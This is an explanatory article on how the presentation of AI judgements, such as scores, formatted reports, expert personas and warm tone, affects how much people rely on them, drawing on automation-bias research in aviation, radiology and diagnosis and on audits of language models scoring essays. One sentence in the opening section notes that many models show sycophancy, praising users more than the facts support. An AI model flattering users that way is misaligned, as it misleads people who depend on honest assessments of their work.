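# How the presentation of AI judgements affects the weight people give them

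## What it means to weigh an AI judgement

People ask AI systems, mainly large language models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to judge things as well as to look things up. A student might want a grade on an essay before handing it in, or a founder might want to know whether a business plan would attract investors. An evaluative output is an AI system's judgement of the quality, risk or worth of something, given as a score, verdict, ranking or written assessment. Psychologists and researchers in human-computer interaction study how much weight people give to these outputs, including how presentation affects that weight. A presentation cue is any feature of the delivery that can change while the judgement stays the same, such as a number, layout, label or tone.

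Suppose a user submits a plan for a new business to an AI system. The system judges the plan competent, since the costs add up, but finds no evidence in it that anyone would buy the product. It could present this judgement as a score of 7.8/10, a report with headings and a list of sources, the opinion of a "senior investment analyst" it has been told to play, or a warm chat message that congratulates the user on the work before bringing up demand.

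These four versions differ in content as well as presentation. The bare score leaves out the demand problem, which is the one thing the user could act on, and the sources in the report may add evidence that the chat message lacks. If people who see the score go ahead with the business and people who read the report do not, the difference may come entirely from what each group learned.

Evaluations are also harder to check than facts. Anyone who doubts an AI's answer about the boiling point of ethanol can look it up, but they can't look up the quality of a business plan. The business's eventual performance is some evidence, but it takes years to emerge and depends partly on luck. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) makes the same point about personal and moral advice, where there may be no single correct answer. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked 240 participants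 to rank three pharmaceutical stocks, chosen from real market data so that several orderings were defensible. With a task like this, researchers can show that the AI influenced people's judgements but not that it misled them.

Checking is even harder when the user has a stake in the verdict. The founder who wrote the plan wants it to be good, so a favourable verdict gives them little reason to look for mistakes. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* cites earlier work in which agreeing with an AI's conclusion made people scrutinise its reasoning less. Favourable verdicts may also be too common, because many models show sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or praise the user more than the facts support.

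### Belief, behaviour and attitude

Suppose the founder reads the assessment and becomes convinced that demand is the weak point. This is persuasion, a change in what a person believes after receiving a message. *Under what influence*, by Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, uses the word only for deliberate attempts to change minds and calls the unplanned effect "influence". The broader sense fits AI assessments better, since a score can change someone's mind whether or not anybody designed it to. Researchers measure persuasion by asking people what they believe before and after the message and taking the difference.

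Reliance is the behaviour of following the AI's judgement in one's own decision. A founder who postpones the launch to interview customers relies on the judgement, even if they privately think it is mistaken. If the plan did contain evidence of demand, but the system misread that page, the postponement is overreliance, which means following the judgement when it is wrong. A common source of overreliance is automation bias, the habit of accepting automated output without checking it adequately. Trust, by contrast, is the opinion that a system is competent or well-meaning, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire.

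Questionnaires about trust or reliance mostly cannot replace measurements of how people behave. In *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026), 300 people played staff in a university support office and judged whether each of 15 students would graduate or drop out, with help from a simulated AI that was wrong about four of them. The correlation between reported trust and how often people agreed with the AI was only 0.25, so trust scores accounted for about 6 per cent of the variation in agreement. People who felt they knew the subject reported more trust in the system but relied on it no more than others did. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a stronger correlation, 0.425, between self-rated reliance and the tendency to follow the AI's recommendation, but this still leaves about four-fifths of the variation unexplained.

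Experiments that vary the delivery show the same gap. When the AI in the stock-ranking study fitted its arguments to the participant's circumstances, the share of people who changed their ranking rose from 35.0 to 59.2 per cent, but none of seven ratings of the AI, including trust, changed detectably. The ratings alone would not have revealed the effect. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) measured persuasion and reliance separately in 407 people deciding on a fictional flood-defence budget that experts recommended and an AI assistant argued against. It measured persuasion by shifts in confidence in the experts, and reliance by changed decisions. The assistant's warmth and its references to the participant's background altered persuasion, but neither detectably altered reliance.

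### Weight of advice

When the judgement is a number, researchers can measure its pull more finely. They ask a participant for a first estimate, show the advice, and ask for a final estimate. The weight of advice is the share of the distance to the advice that the person covers:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

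If someone first rates the plan at 60 out of 100, sees an AI rating of 80 and settles on 70, they have moved 10 of a possible 20 points, which is a weight of 0.5. Staying at 60 gives a weight of 0, and adopting 80 gives 1. Reacting against the advice and dropping to 55 gives −0.25. If the person's first rating already equals the AI's, the weight is undefined because calculating it would mean dividing by zero.

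People usually stay closer to their first estimate than to the advice. Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, put the common average weight on advice at 0.2 to 0.3, and Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, found that people weighted their own opinion above the adviser's. *Context of advice* points out that equal weighting is right only if the advice is exactly as reliable as one's own first estimate, though researchers often treat 0.5 as the sensible weight and anything lower as stubbornness. A founder with ten years in a trade may be right to give a chatbot's rating of its market a weight of 0.1.

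The average also doesn't show how individuals responded. In Himmelstein and Budescu's model, a person may decline the advice, adopt it outright or compromise. A mean of 0.5 could therefore come from half the participants ignoring the AI and half copying it, with nobody settling on 70. The label "senior investment analyst" might lead some people who would have declined the advice to adopt it, or it might move everyone who compromises slightly closer to the advice, and the mean could rise by the same amount either way.

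Small choices in the calculation can also change which source appears to get the most weight. In the forecasting experiment of *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), participants received advice from a company's AI, a personal AI or a human expert. The average weights of advice were 0.38, 0.41 and 0.44 respectively, so the human expert ranked first. These averages leave out rounds where the first forecast and the advice were less than five units apart, and they cut off ratios below 0 or above 1. A regression over all the rounds, in which large gaps count for more, put the company's AI first at 0.65, with the other two at 0.55. The confidence interval for the human expert's figure was 0.37 to 0.71, so neither ordering is well supported.

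Advice can also make people more confident, which the formula doesn't measure. Schultze et al. (2015) found that people who did not change their estimate could still become more confident in it, especially when the advice was close to it. A founder who had privately given the plan 77 and then reads "7.8/10" may keep the 77 but be much more confident in it.

### Switches, and right and wrong advice

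Many judgements, such as whether to fund a plan, are not expressed as a number. For either-or decisions like this, *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) defines two measures. The agreement fraction is the share of all cases in which the person's final decision matches the AI's. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person switched to the AI's answer.

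If an investor reviews 40 plans, initially disagrees with the AI on ten and gives way on four of those ten, the agreement fraction is 34 out of 40, or 0.85, and the switch fraction is 0.4. The agreement fraction overstates deference because the investor and the AI had independently reached the same view on 30 plans. In the student-support study, agreement was 0.733, but people who disagreed with the AI switched at a rate of only 0.347. In Campagner and colleagues' data from 330 clinicians, agreement reached 81 per cent, but their index of influence, which is agreement after the advice minus agreement before it, never exceeded 0.27.

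Papers that report a "switch fraction" don't all use the same denominator, so their figures may not be directly comparable. Campagner and colleagues divide by all the recommendations given, which would turn the investor's 0.4 into 0.1. Collecting a first answer may also change behaviour. Spillner and colleagues found that people who had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's accepted more wrong advice than people who saw it immediately, the reverse of what an earlier experiment had found.

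A switch can be an improvement or a mistake, and the switch fraction counts both alike. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, set out the possible patterns. Four of them involve an initial disagreement:

| First decision | AI's judgement | Final decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | right | right | good advice accepted |
| wrong | right | wrong | good advice refused (underreliance) |
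| right | wrong | right | bad advice refused |
| right | wrong | wrong | bad advice accepted (overreliance) |

Of the 22 experiments in the review, ten use these rows to calculate separate rates for accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice. Ten more use an older, looser measure that also counts it as overreliance when the person and the AI were both wrong from the start, even though the AI may not have changed the person's answer.

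Some arithmetic shows why a single overall figure misleads. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) gives a formula for how often a person with an AI adviser ends up right. Write $h$ for the person's accuracy alone and $a$ for the AI's, $H$ for the rate at which the person takes good advice after a wrong first answer, and $F$ for the rate at which they take bad advice after a right one:

$$\text{final accuracy} = ha + h(1-a)(1-F) + (1-h)aH$$

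Suppose the person is right 60 per cent of the time and the AI 80 per cent, with $H$ at 0.5 and $F$ at 0.2. Final accuracy is then 73.6 per cent. If a more impressive layout makes people readier to accept all advice, raising $H$ to 0.7 and $F$ to 0.4, accuracy rises to 77.6 per cent, even though people accept bad advice twice as often. If the person is instead right 80 per cent of the time and the AI 60 per cent, the same change in $H$ and $F$ lowers accuracy from 79.6 to 75.6 per cent.

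*Misplaced Trust* (2020) found that giving people information about a machine-learning system, including its training data and performance, led them to follow both its correct and its incorrect recommendations more often. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised appropriate reliance, which means following right advice and rejecting wrong advice, by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. But there was no sign that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad when the results were split by whether the AI was right. Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

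### The elaboration likelihood model

The best-known theory of why a layout or a job title influences people is the elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed around 1980. "Elaboration" means thinking a message through. People who are able and motivated to do this take the "central route" and respond to the arguments. People who lack the ability or motivation take the "peripheral route" and rely on surface cues, such as how expert or pleasant the source seems. According to *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), motivation and ability depend on things like personal relevance and prior knowledge.

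Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, tested the idea on undergraduates, who heard strong or weak arguments from a more or less expert source for a policy they were inclined to oppose. According to a demonstration of the method by JoVE, a publisher of filmed experiments, the students believed they were rating a recording's sound quality, and were told that the policy would affect them either soon or much later. Argument quality counted for more than the source when the policy was close, and for less when it was distant. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, had found a similar pattern. Readers who expected to discuss the topic later changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two, and the communicator's likability made no difference to them. Other readers were influenced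 by likability but not by the number of arguments.

For the business plan, the model predicts that a founder who knows the market and has savings in the venture will focus on the missing evidence of demand and hardly notice the headings, while a competition judge skimming the fortieth plan of the day will rely on the 7.8. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 experiments used lay people or crowd workers, who often had little at stake in the task. Surface cues should influence such participants most, so laboratory results may overstate how much those cues would sway the founder. But having a stake provides motivation without the ability to judge the evidence. A first-time founder may care a great deal and still not know how to assess evidence of demand, and the model predicts that this founder will also take the peripheral route.

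Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) disputed the theory, proposing that persuasion has a single route, in which an argument and a source's expertise both serve as evidence for a conclusion. *A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002) reports that when Areni and Lutz tested the original materials, the "strong" arguments differed from the "weak" ones only in how desirable their promised outcomes were, not in how well they supported the claim that those outcomes would follow. If so, the involved students may have responded more to the appeal of the outcomes than to the quality of the reasoning.

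Argument and cue are especially hard to separate in AI text. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026) found that language models persuade mostly through logic, evidence and structured reasoning, while people rely more on emotion and social pressure. But a reader can respond to the look of reasoning without following it. For example, the sources at the end of the business-plan report are only a cue unless the reader opens them and considers the evidence.

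### Holding the judgement constant

A clean test of presentation therefore needs the same judgement in every condition, with participants assigned to conditions at random. Yin and colleagues did this with 1,994 participants, who predicted whether people at speed-dating events would want to see their dates again. The researchers told some participants nothing about the accuracy of the model advising them, and told others that it was 60, 70, 90 or 95 per cent. Everyone saw identical predictions on the same forty cases, but participants given a figure of 90 or 95 per cent generally followed the model more. The researchers did not have to lie about accuracy, because they built four models that had the stated accuracies on a larger set of cases and made the same predictions on the forty.

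The standard is harder to meet with conversational AI, because a model told to be warm may soften its judgement as well as its tone. Yazan and colleagues dealt with this by writing the assistant's counterarguments in advance and giving it a fixed template for its answers. Rahman and colleagues similarly kept the recommendation, the evidence and the order of the argument the same while varying how the AI spoke and how it related the case to the participant's life.

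For the business plan, all four versions would have to include "competent, but no evidence of demand", both beside the 7.8 and in the chat message, and the report could not cite anything the other three leave out. The experiment would also need some plans for which this judgement is false because an appendix contains solid evidence of demand. Without those plans, researchers could not tell whether a version helps people recognise a sound judgement or makes them more willing to accept any judgement.

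## Automation bias and deference to a bare AI verdict

By the 1990s, researchers were planting false computer judgements in experiments. The early ones were short messages on a display, with no reasons, expert persona or conversation, so they give a baseline for more elaborate presentations. If people already follow a bare verdict when it is wrong, a polished report or a warm tone accounts only for any further deference.

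The term automation bias comes from aviation. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied pilots of "glass cockpits", where computer displays replace dials. They used the term for the errors pilots make when they rely on automated cues instead of checking the instruments.

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes two such errors. A commission error is acting on a wrong prompt without verifying it, or despite information that contradicts it. An investor would make one by turning down a sound business plan because an AI scored it 3/10. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. The investor would make one by overlooking a missing licence because the AI's list of risks left it out.

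Skitka tested 80 students on a simple flight simulator. They used a joystick to track a moving target while watching four gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a waypoint. Half had a computer aid that announced these events and recommended a response. Skitka told them that the aid sometimes made mistakes and that the gauges and map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six others. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while those without it missed 0.18 of the same six. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and all but one followed at least one.

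The students underrated the aid, putting its reliability at about 82 per cent when it was really 94. On Skitka's averages, they gave about 11 more correct responses than the unaided group on the 88 events where the aid worked and about six fewer on the other twelve, which left them five ahead overall. Deferring to a system that is usually right can therefore improve overall performance even when it produces glaring errors. The students would have done better still by checking the gauges every time, but the joystick task competed for their attention.

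### Following without being persuaded

Unlike persuasion, automation bias does not require a message that changes a belief. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which pilots received a false engine-fire warning. Although the researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other indicators of a fire, nearly all of them shut down the engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. They may have briefly believed there was a fire, but nothing had persuaded them that such a warning justified a shutdown.

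Omission errors are even less like persuasion, because the computer gives no message. A student who misses a red gauge has stopped looking. Skitka and her colleagues suggested that people save effort where they can, and that they try less hard when they share a task with a computer, much as they do when they share one with other people.

The reasons and tone of an AI verdict may change what a founder thinks of a plan, while a tidy display may only make checking the verdict seem unnecessary. Researchers cannot distinguish these effects if they record only the final decision.

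### Wrong verdicts in breast imaging

Radiologists sum up a mammogram in one category of a standard scale called BI-RADS, which makes it easy for experimenters to supply a made-up AI verdict. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a category that supposedly came from an AI system but was in fact simulated. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

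| Experience | Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The gap in each row is larger than the harm from wrong advice because it also includes the benefit of correct advice. The two can't be separated because nobody read the mammograms unaided. If the least experienced group would have been right 60 per cent of the time alone, for example, correct suggestions raised their accuracy by about 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by about 40. *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, shows an interface with a heatmap that readers could switch on and off, so the verdict was not completely bare.

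*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, October 2026) describes a similar experiment that used a percentage instead of a category. Twenty radiology residents (doctors training in the specialty) read 15 written cases that ChatGPT-4 Turbo had drafted and two radiologists had checked. Each case carried the line "AI estimated malignancy risk: XX%". For each case, half the residents saw a figure that fitted the case and half saw a misleading one, 33 to 80 percentage points away from the fitting figure. Every resident saw a mixture of the two.

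The ten early-stage residents, in their first three years, chose the right management (such as a biopsy or a follow-up scan) in 77.3 per cent of cases when the estimates fitted the case and 45.3 per cent when they were misleading. The ten advanced residents' accuracy hardly changed, from 90.7 to 89.3 per cent. On malignant cases, the early-stage residents' accuracy fell from 92 to 48 per cent.

Rather like the pilots, some residents acted on the AI's estimate without accepting what it implied about the findings. When residents put the findings of a misleading case in the right BI-RADS group, they still followed the estimate and chose the wrong management 19.4 per cent of the time. They also had low confidence in the misleading estimates, with a median of 3 out of 5 among early-stage residents and 1 among advanced ones.

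The size of these effects is very uncertain because each group had only ten people. The published interval for the early-stage drop is 17 to 47 percentage points, but it treats 150 answers from ten residents as independent, so the real uncertainty could be larger. The percentage also appeared beside a written "AI interpretation", so it is hard to attribute the effects to the number alone. Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number already seen, may have contributed. Neither this experiment nor the mammography study compared a number with the same judgement in another format, so they show that people defer to an AI verdict, but not that they defer more to a score than to a sentence.

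A larger study did include an unaided baseline. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, Jabbour and colleagues surveyed clinicians at hospitals in 13 US states, who diagnosed nine written cases. McKnight's Senior Living reports that the clinicians were right 73.0 per cent of the time without AI, and that predictions from a standard AI model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, while predictions from a systematically biased one lowered it by 11.3. That drop is far smaller than the gaps in the mammography table, which also include the benefit of correct advice.

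### What the system fails to flag

In most medical experiments, researchers plant wrong suggestions, which can produce only commission errors. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, also looked at cancers that an AI had missed. Ten readers from the British NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms unaided. Six weeks later they read them again with a commercial tool that marks suspicious regions and scores each from 0 to 100. On the 14 cancers that the tool had missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71 to 39 per cent. Eye-tracking showed slightly fewer fixations on these cases, 0.44 a second against 0.47.

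The readers improved on false alarms. Of the 14 healthy cases that the tool had wrongly marked, they correctly cleared a median of 21 per cent unaided and 39 per cent when they could see the marks. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* quotes the researchers' interpretation that human readers may dismiss false alarms. If so, an AI's missed cancers are more dangerous than its false alarms, at least for experienced readers.

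But the readers may have taken low scores from the tool as reassurance, in which case they were deferring to it on false alarms too. The tool displayed any mark that scored 10 or more, and its three marks on one normal mammogram scored 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers had flagged that mammogram unaided, and only two did so with the AI. Everyone also read without the AI first, so a general shift towards recalling fewer women in the second round would produce the same results.

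### Wrong advice from a language model

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, who had all completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Half could consult ChatGPT-4o's unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a copy of the trial's registration, describes the errors as subtle but identifiable by trained doctors. Using the recommendations was optional, but about 70 per cent of doctors in each group did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

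Doctors given sound advice scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points, with a confidence interval from 8.3 to 19.7. The leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5 per cent of cases in the first group and 76.1 per cent in the second. These averages include three cases for which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the adjusted gap was about 28 points on the three cases with flawed advice for the second group.

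The trial is often relevant to claims about AI training, but Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that every participant had taken the course, so the trial cannot show how much the course helped. The trial also had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether flawed advice was worse than none. A ChatGPT recommendation can contain reasons as well as a diagnosis, so part of the effect may be ordinary persuasion. The follow-up, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, planted errors in ChatGPT-5.1's advice to 72 doctors, but all of them received the errors because the study was designed to test a warning.

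Doctors can also defer too little. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 doctors to work through difficult cases with or without GPT-4. According to Sánchez, the median score was 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. Doctors would have done much better by adopting its answers. The trial did not measure why they gained so little. They may have distrusted the model or prompted it poorly.

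### A hospital trial with no sign of copying

Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, looked for automation bias in working hospitals. Their chatbot, PreA, interviews patients before they see a specialist and writes a report with their medical history, preliminary diagnoses and suggested tests. The trial covered 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two medical centres in western China. For two-thirds of the patients, the specialist read PreA's report just before the consultation. For the rest, the specialist saw only the patient's age and sex.

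The researchers then tested whether a classifier could identify from the specialists' notes which patients had used PreA. It performed close to chance. They also compared the history, examination, diagnosis, tests and treatment plan separately and found no significant differences. Blinded reviewers rated the PreA reports as more complete than the specialists' notes, so wholesale copying would probably have made the notes for patients who used PreA detectably different.

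However, the researchers had deliberately made copying difficult. Specialists read the report on the patient's phone, so they could not paste it into their notes. They spent an average of 15 seconds on it, but it may still have influenced them. Of the 72 specialists who found PreA useful for their decisions, 63 named its diagnostic suggestions among its most valuable features.

The trial also provides little evidence about how specialists respond to wrong advice, because it included no deliberate errors. PreA's diagnoses agreed with the specialists' notes in 66.7 per cent of cases. Disagreement was at most 5.7 per cent in each of the three areas compared, and most of the remaining notes were blank. Specialists may have agreed with PreA without deferring to it. They could also have accepted most of its rare mistakes without making the two sets of notes look different overall.

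### Task, experience and planted errors

The specialists in China could question and examine their patients. Doctors reading a written case have only the text and the AI's opinion, so a wrong verdict makes up more of the information they have. Sánchez suggests that the ease of checking matters too. A radiologist can check a marked region by looking at it, while checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. He presents this as a hypothesis, and Skitka's flight simulator experiment is evidence against a simple version of it. The students could check each instruction by glancing at a gauge, but they still followed about two-thirds of the wrong ones.

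Timing probably does not explain the difference. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes research in which doctors deferred more when they saw an AI's suggestion before forming their own view. Specialists received PreA's report before speaking to the patient, which should have increased deference.

Experience helps, but by widely varying amounts across studies, perhaps because it protects people mainly when it lets them see that the verdict is wrong. The very experienced radiologists in the mammography study lost 37 points when the suggestion was wrong, while the advanced residents lost about one. The residents, in their fourth and fifth years, were probably not better judges than radiologists who averaged more than 15 years' experience. But their cases described the findings in words, so a trained reader could apply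 the BI-RADS rules directly and notice that a low percentage did not fit. The radiologists had to interpret an image, where a neighbouring category may look reasonable.

The expertise also has to be in the subject. The doctors in Pakistan knew about AI errors in general and still missed some of the errors in front of them. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026), a review of medical education, reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often than specialists do. A first-time founder is in a similar position when an AI rates the market for a product, though nobody in these studies was judging their own work.

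People sometimes defer to an AI no more than to a person, or even less. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy to a similar extent whether it was attributed to an AI or a human expert. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the odds that a second reader would correct a wrong first opinion were about twice as high when it came from an AI as when it came from a colleague. Overall accuracy was still lower with the AI (80.8 per cent against 85.0) because the AI raised more false alarms.

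The effect on overall accuracy also depends on how often the AI is wrong. In the mammography study, 30 per cent of the suggestions in the main set were planted errors. At that rate, the 60-point gap for inexperienced radiologists makes their overall accuracy 18 points lower than it would be if the AI were always right. If 5 per cent were wrong and the radiologists responded in the same way, the loss would be 3 points. But they might respond differently, because frequent errors can make people suspicious and a long run of correct verdicts gives them less reason to check the next one.

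People can fail to catch an automated system's errors. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of automated readings of heart tracings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10 per cent led to unnecessary drug treatment.

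## Numerical scores and stated confidence

A number in an AI judgement can describe either the work under review or how sure the system is of its judgement. The "7.8/10" on the business plan rates the plan, while "85% confident" describes the system's certainty about a rating. Any level of confidence can accompany any score, since a system might be almost sure that a plan deserves a 4 or very unsure about a 9. A higher score should make the founder think more highly of the plan, whereas greater confidence should make the founder give the score more weight, whether it is good or bad.

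People can confuse a numerical score with stated confidence, for example by reading 7.8/10 as a 78 per cent chance of success. The two also overlap when the question has a yes-or-no answer. The malignancy percentages in the breast-imaging experiment described the patient's risk, but an estimate of 95 per cent also implied near-certainty about the diagnosis.

### Anchoring

The best-known demonstration of anchoring is Tversky and Kahneman (1974). As Collins recounts in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, they spun a wheel numbered from 0 to 100 and rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They asked people who had watched the spin whether the share of African countries in the United Nations was above or below that number, and then asked them to estimate the share. Those who saw 10 estimated 25 per cent, and those who saw 65 estimated 45 per cent. The usual explanation is that people start from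 the anchor and adjust, but stop too soon.

The wheel's two stopping points were 55 apart and the estimates 20 apart, so about 36 per cent of the difference carried over into the estimates. That is slightly more than the average weight of 0.2 to 0.3 that people give to advice. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the people watching the wheel gave no first estimate, but they show how much a number can influence people's estimates even when it contains no information.

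The wheel appeared to be random, so nobody had a good reason to move towards it, but an AI's score may contain information. A founder who moves halfway towards the AI's score has a weight of advice of 0.5, whether the score anchored them or they decided that the AI had noticed something. When participants in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* saw forecasts from two AI systems together, they kept only about a third of the weight on their own first forecast. This is a large shift, but some of it was probably sensible.

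To isolate anchoring, researchers would have to show people an AI score the people know is irrelevant, such as the score for somebody else's plan, and see whether their estimates still move. Radiology residents who follow a misleading percentage, or teachers who move towards a wrong mark, may believe the number reflects a real assessment. The claim that AI scores anchor people as well as inform them is therefore largely an inference from experiments like the wheel experiment.

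Earlier scores can also affect AI judges. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tested models that graded answers from 0 to 5, and reports that earlier scores made their judgements less independent. In one condition, the prompt presented the answer as a revision. In another, it also gave an earlier score, which the researchers had picked at random between 0 and 3.99 but presented as genuine. The second prompt included some other details about the earlier attempt, so the comparison does not completely isolate the effect of the score. Still, if a founder includes an old score when asking an AI for a fresh opinion, that score may influence the answer.

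### Precise and round numbers

In *Show Me the Numbers* (2014), Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer proposed that people take precision as a sign of confidence. The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* describes their two experiments. In one, volunteers rated how confident other people had been in their answers to geography questions, and gave higher ratings when the answer was "20.85 miles" than when it was "21 miles". In the other, a game modelled on the television show *The Price Is Right*, volunteers saw price suggestions from audience members, some round ($60) and some precise ($63), and then chose which members would help them with later prices. They preferred those who had suggested precise prices.

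Treating a person's precision as a sign of accuracy is often sensible. Someone who puts a shop 850 metres away is more likely to have measured the distance than someone who puts it at about a kilometre. Welsh, Navarro and Begg found that when people make uncertain estimates, those with more significant figures tend to be more accurate, and the people who give them tend to be more confident. Precision also added information beyond the confidence that people reported.

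The number of digits in an AI's score usually depends on what the prompt asks for. Rangel and Davalos (2026), in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, told language models to mark school essays with a whole number from 1 to 6. If they had asked for two decimal places, the models could have supplied them without knowing anything more about the essays. Treating decimals as a sign of careful measurement works for scores given by people, but it may not work for an AI's.

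*How numeric advice precision affects advice taking* (Schultze and Loschelder, 2020) tested 195 people and found that they followed advice more as it became more precise, although the relationship was not strong. The results favoured this over the prediction that very precise advice would backfire because it looked implausible. People who thought the advice was better also followed it more, which fits the idea that they used precision to judge quality.

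*When do you trust AI?* (Kim, Giroux and Lee, 2021) reports five studies of product recommendations. People responded more favourably to precise information from an AI than to imprecise information, and were more willing to act on it. Trust appeared to explain part of the effect, and the size of the effect depended on how accurate the AI's information was and how good the product was. The studies measured evaluations and intentions in shopping, where people have less personal investment than a founder has in a business plan. They don't show how much more a score of 7.8 would sway a founder than a score of 8.

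Precise numbers can also be harder to remember. In *Round Numbers Can Sharpen Cognition*, Nguyen, Hofman and Goldstein (2022) gave people news stories with either precise or rounded figures. Those who read the rounded figures were better at approximating the precise ones afterwards. A single 7.8 is easy to remember, but a page of sub-scores to two decimal places might leave the founder with a worse idea of the results than a page of whole numbers.

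### What an AI score is worth

How much weight a score deserves depends on how well the system can measure quality. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve language models from four companies each score 977 practice essays three times. The essays were for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, which is marked out of 1,000.

The models were about equally good by the usual test, the correlation between their scores and human marks, which ranged from 0.47 to 0.56. But on average, Meta's Llama 3.3 gave 30 points more than the human markers, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 189 fewer, a difference of 219 points. Correlation doesn't measure a gap like this. If a marker takes 200 points off every essay, the correlation doesn't change, because the essays stay in the same order and the same distance apart.

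Trained people differ much less than models do. On a set of English essays, the average marks of two human raters differed by at most about 1 per cent of the scale, while the gap between the harshest and most lenient of eleven models was 15 to 33 per cent. Comparing the extremes of eleven models with only two people exaggerates the contrast, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations, a measure of spread. The standard deviation for the models was still 8 to 15 times as large as for the people.

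These differences matter most when a score has to clear a threshold. With a pass mark of 600, 56 per cent of all the essays passed on the human marks but failed on the scores from Amazon's Nova Lite. Sunkavalli then used 100 human-marked essays to estimate how harshly the model marked, and corrected for it. Wrong fails fell to 10 per cent of essays, but 16 per cent now passed wrongly. The human marks are an imperfect standard because they came from unidentified markers on websites that correct practice essays, but the 219-point gap between the models does not depend on them.

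Upgrading a model can also shift its scores. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower on average than Sonnet 4.5, or 13 per cent of the scale. Amazon's newer Nova 2 Lite scored them 125 points higher than Nova Lite. A founder who improves a plan and resubmits it after an upgrade might therefore see the score fall, or might think the revisions caused a rise that came from the new model.

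### Reading the decimal place

Suppose the system that gave the business plan a 7.8 is as noisy as the average model in Sunkavalli's audit. When a model scored the same essay again, its scores had a variance of 1,877, or a standard deviation of about 43 points in 1,000. On a ten-point scale that is 0.43, so the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 0.61. If the noise follows a bell curve, a second run would produce exactly 7.8 only about one time in fifteen, and would be more than half a point away about two times in five.

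Averaging solves this problem. The mean of 16 runs would have a standard deviation of about 0.11, so the decimal place would be fairly steady. But it would not be much more accurate. Even the models closest to the human marks had a typical error of 165 points, or 1.65 on the ten-point scale, after averaging three runs. Removing all the remaining noise would reduce that to roughly

$$\sqrt{165^2 - \frac{1877}{3}} \approx 163 \text{ points}$$

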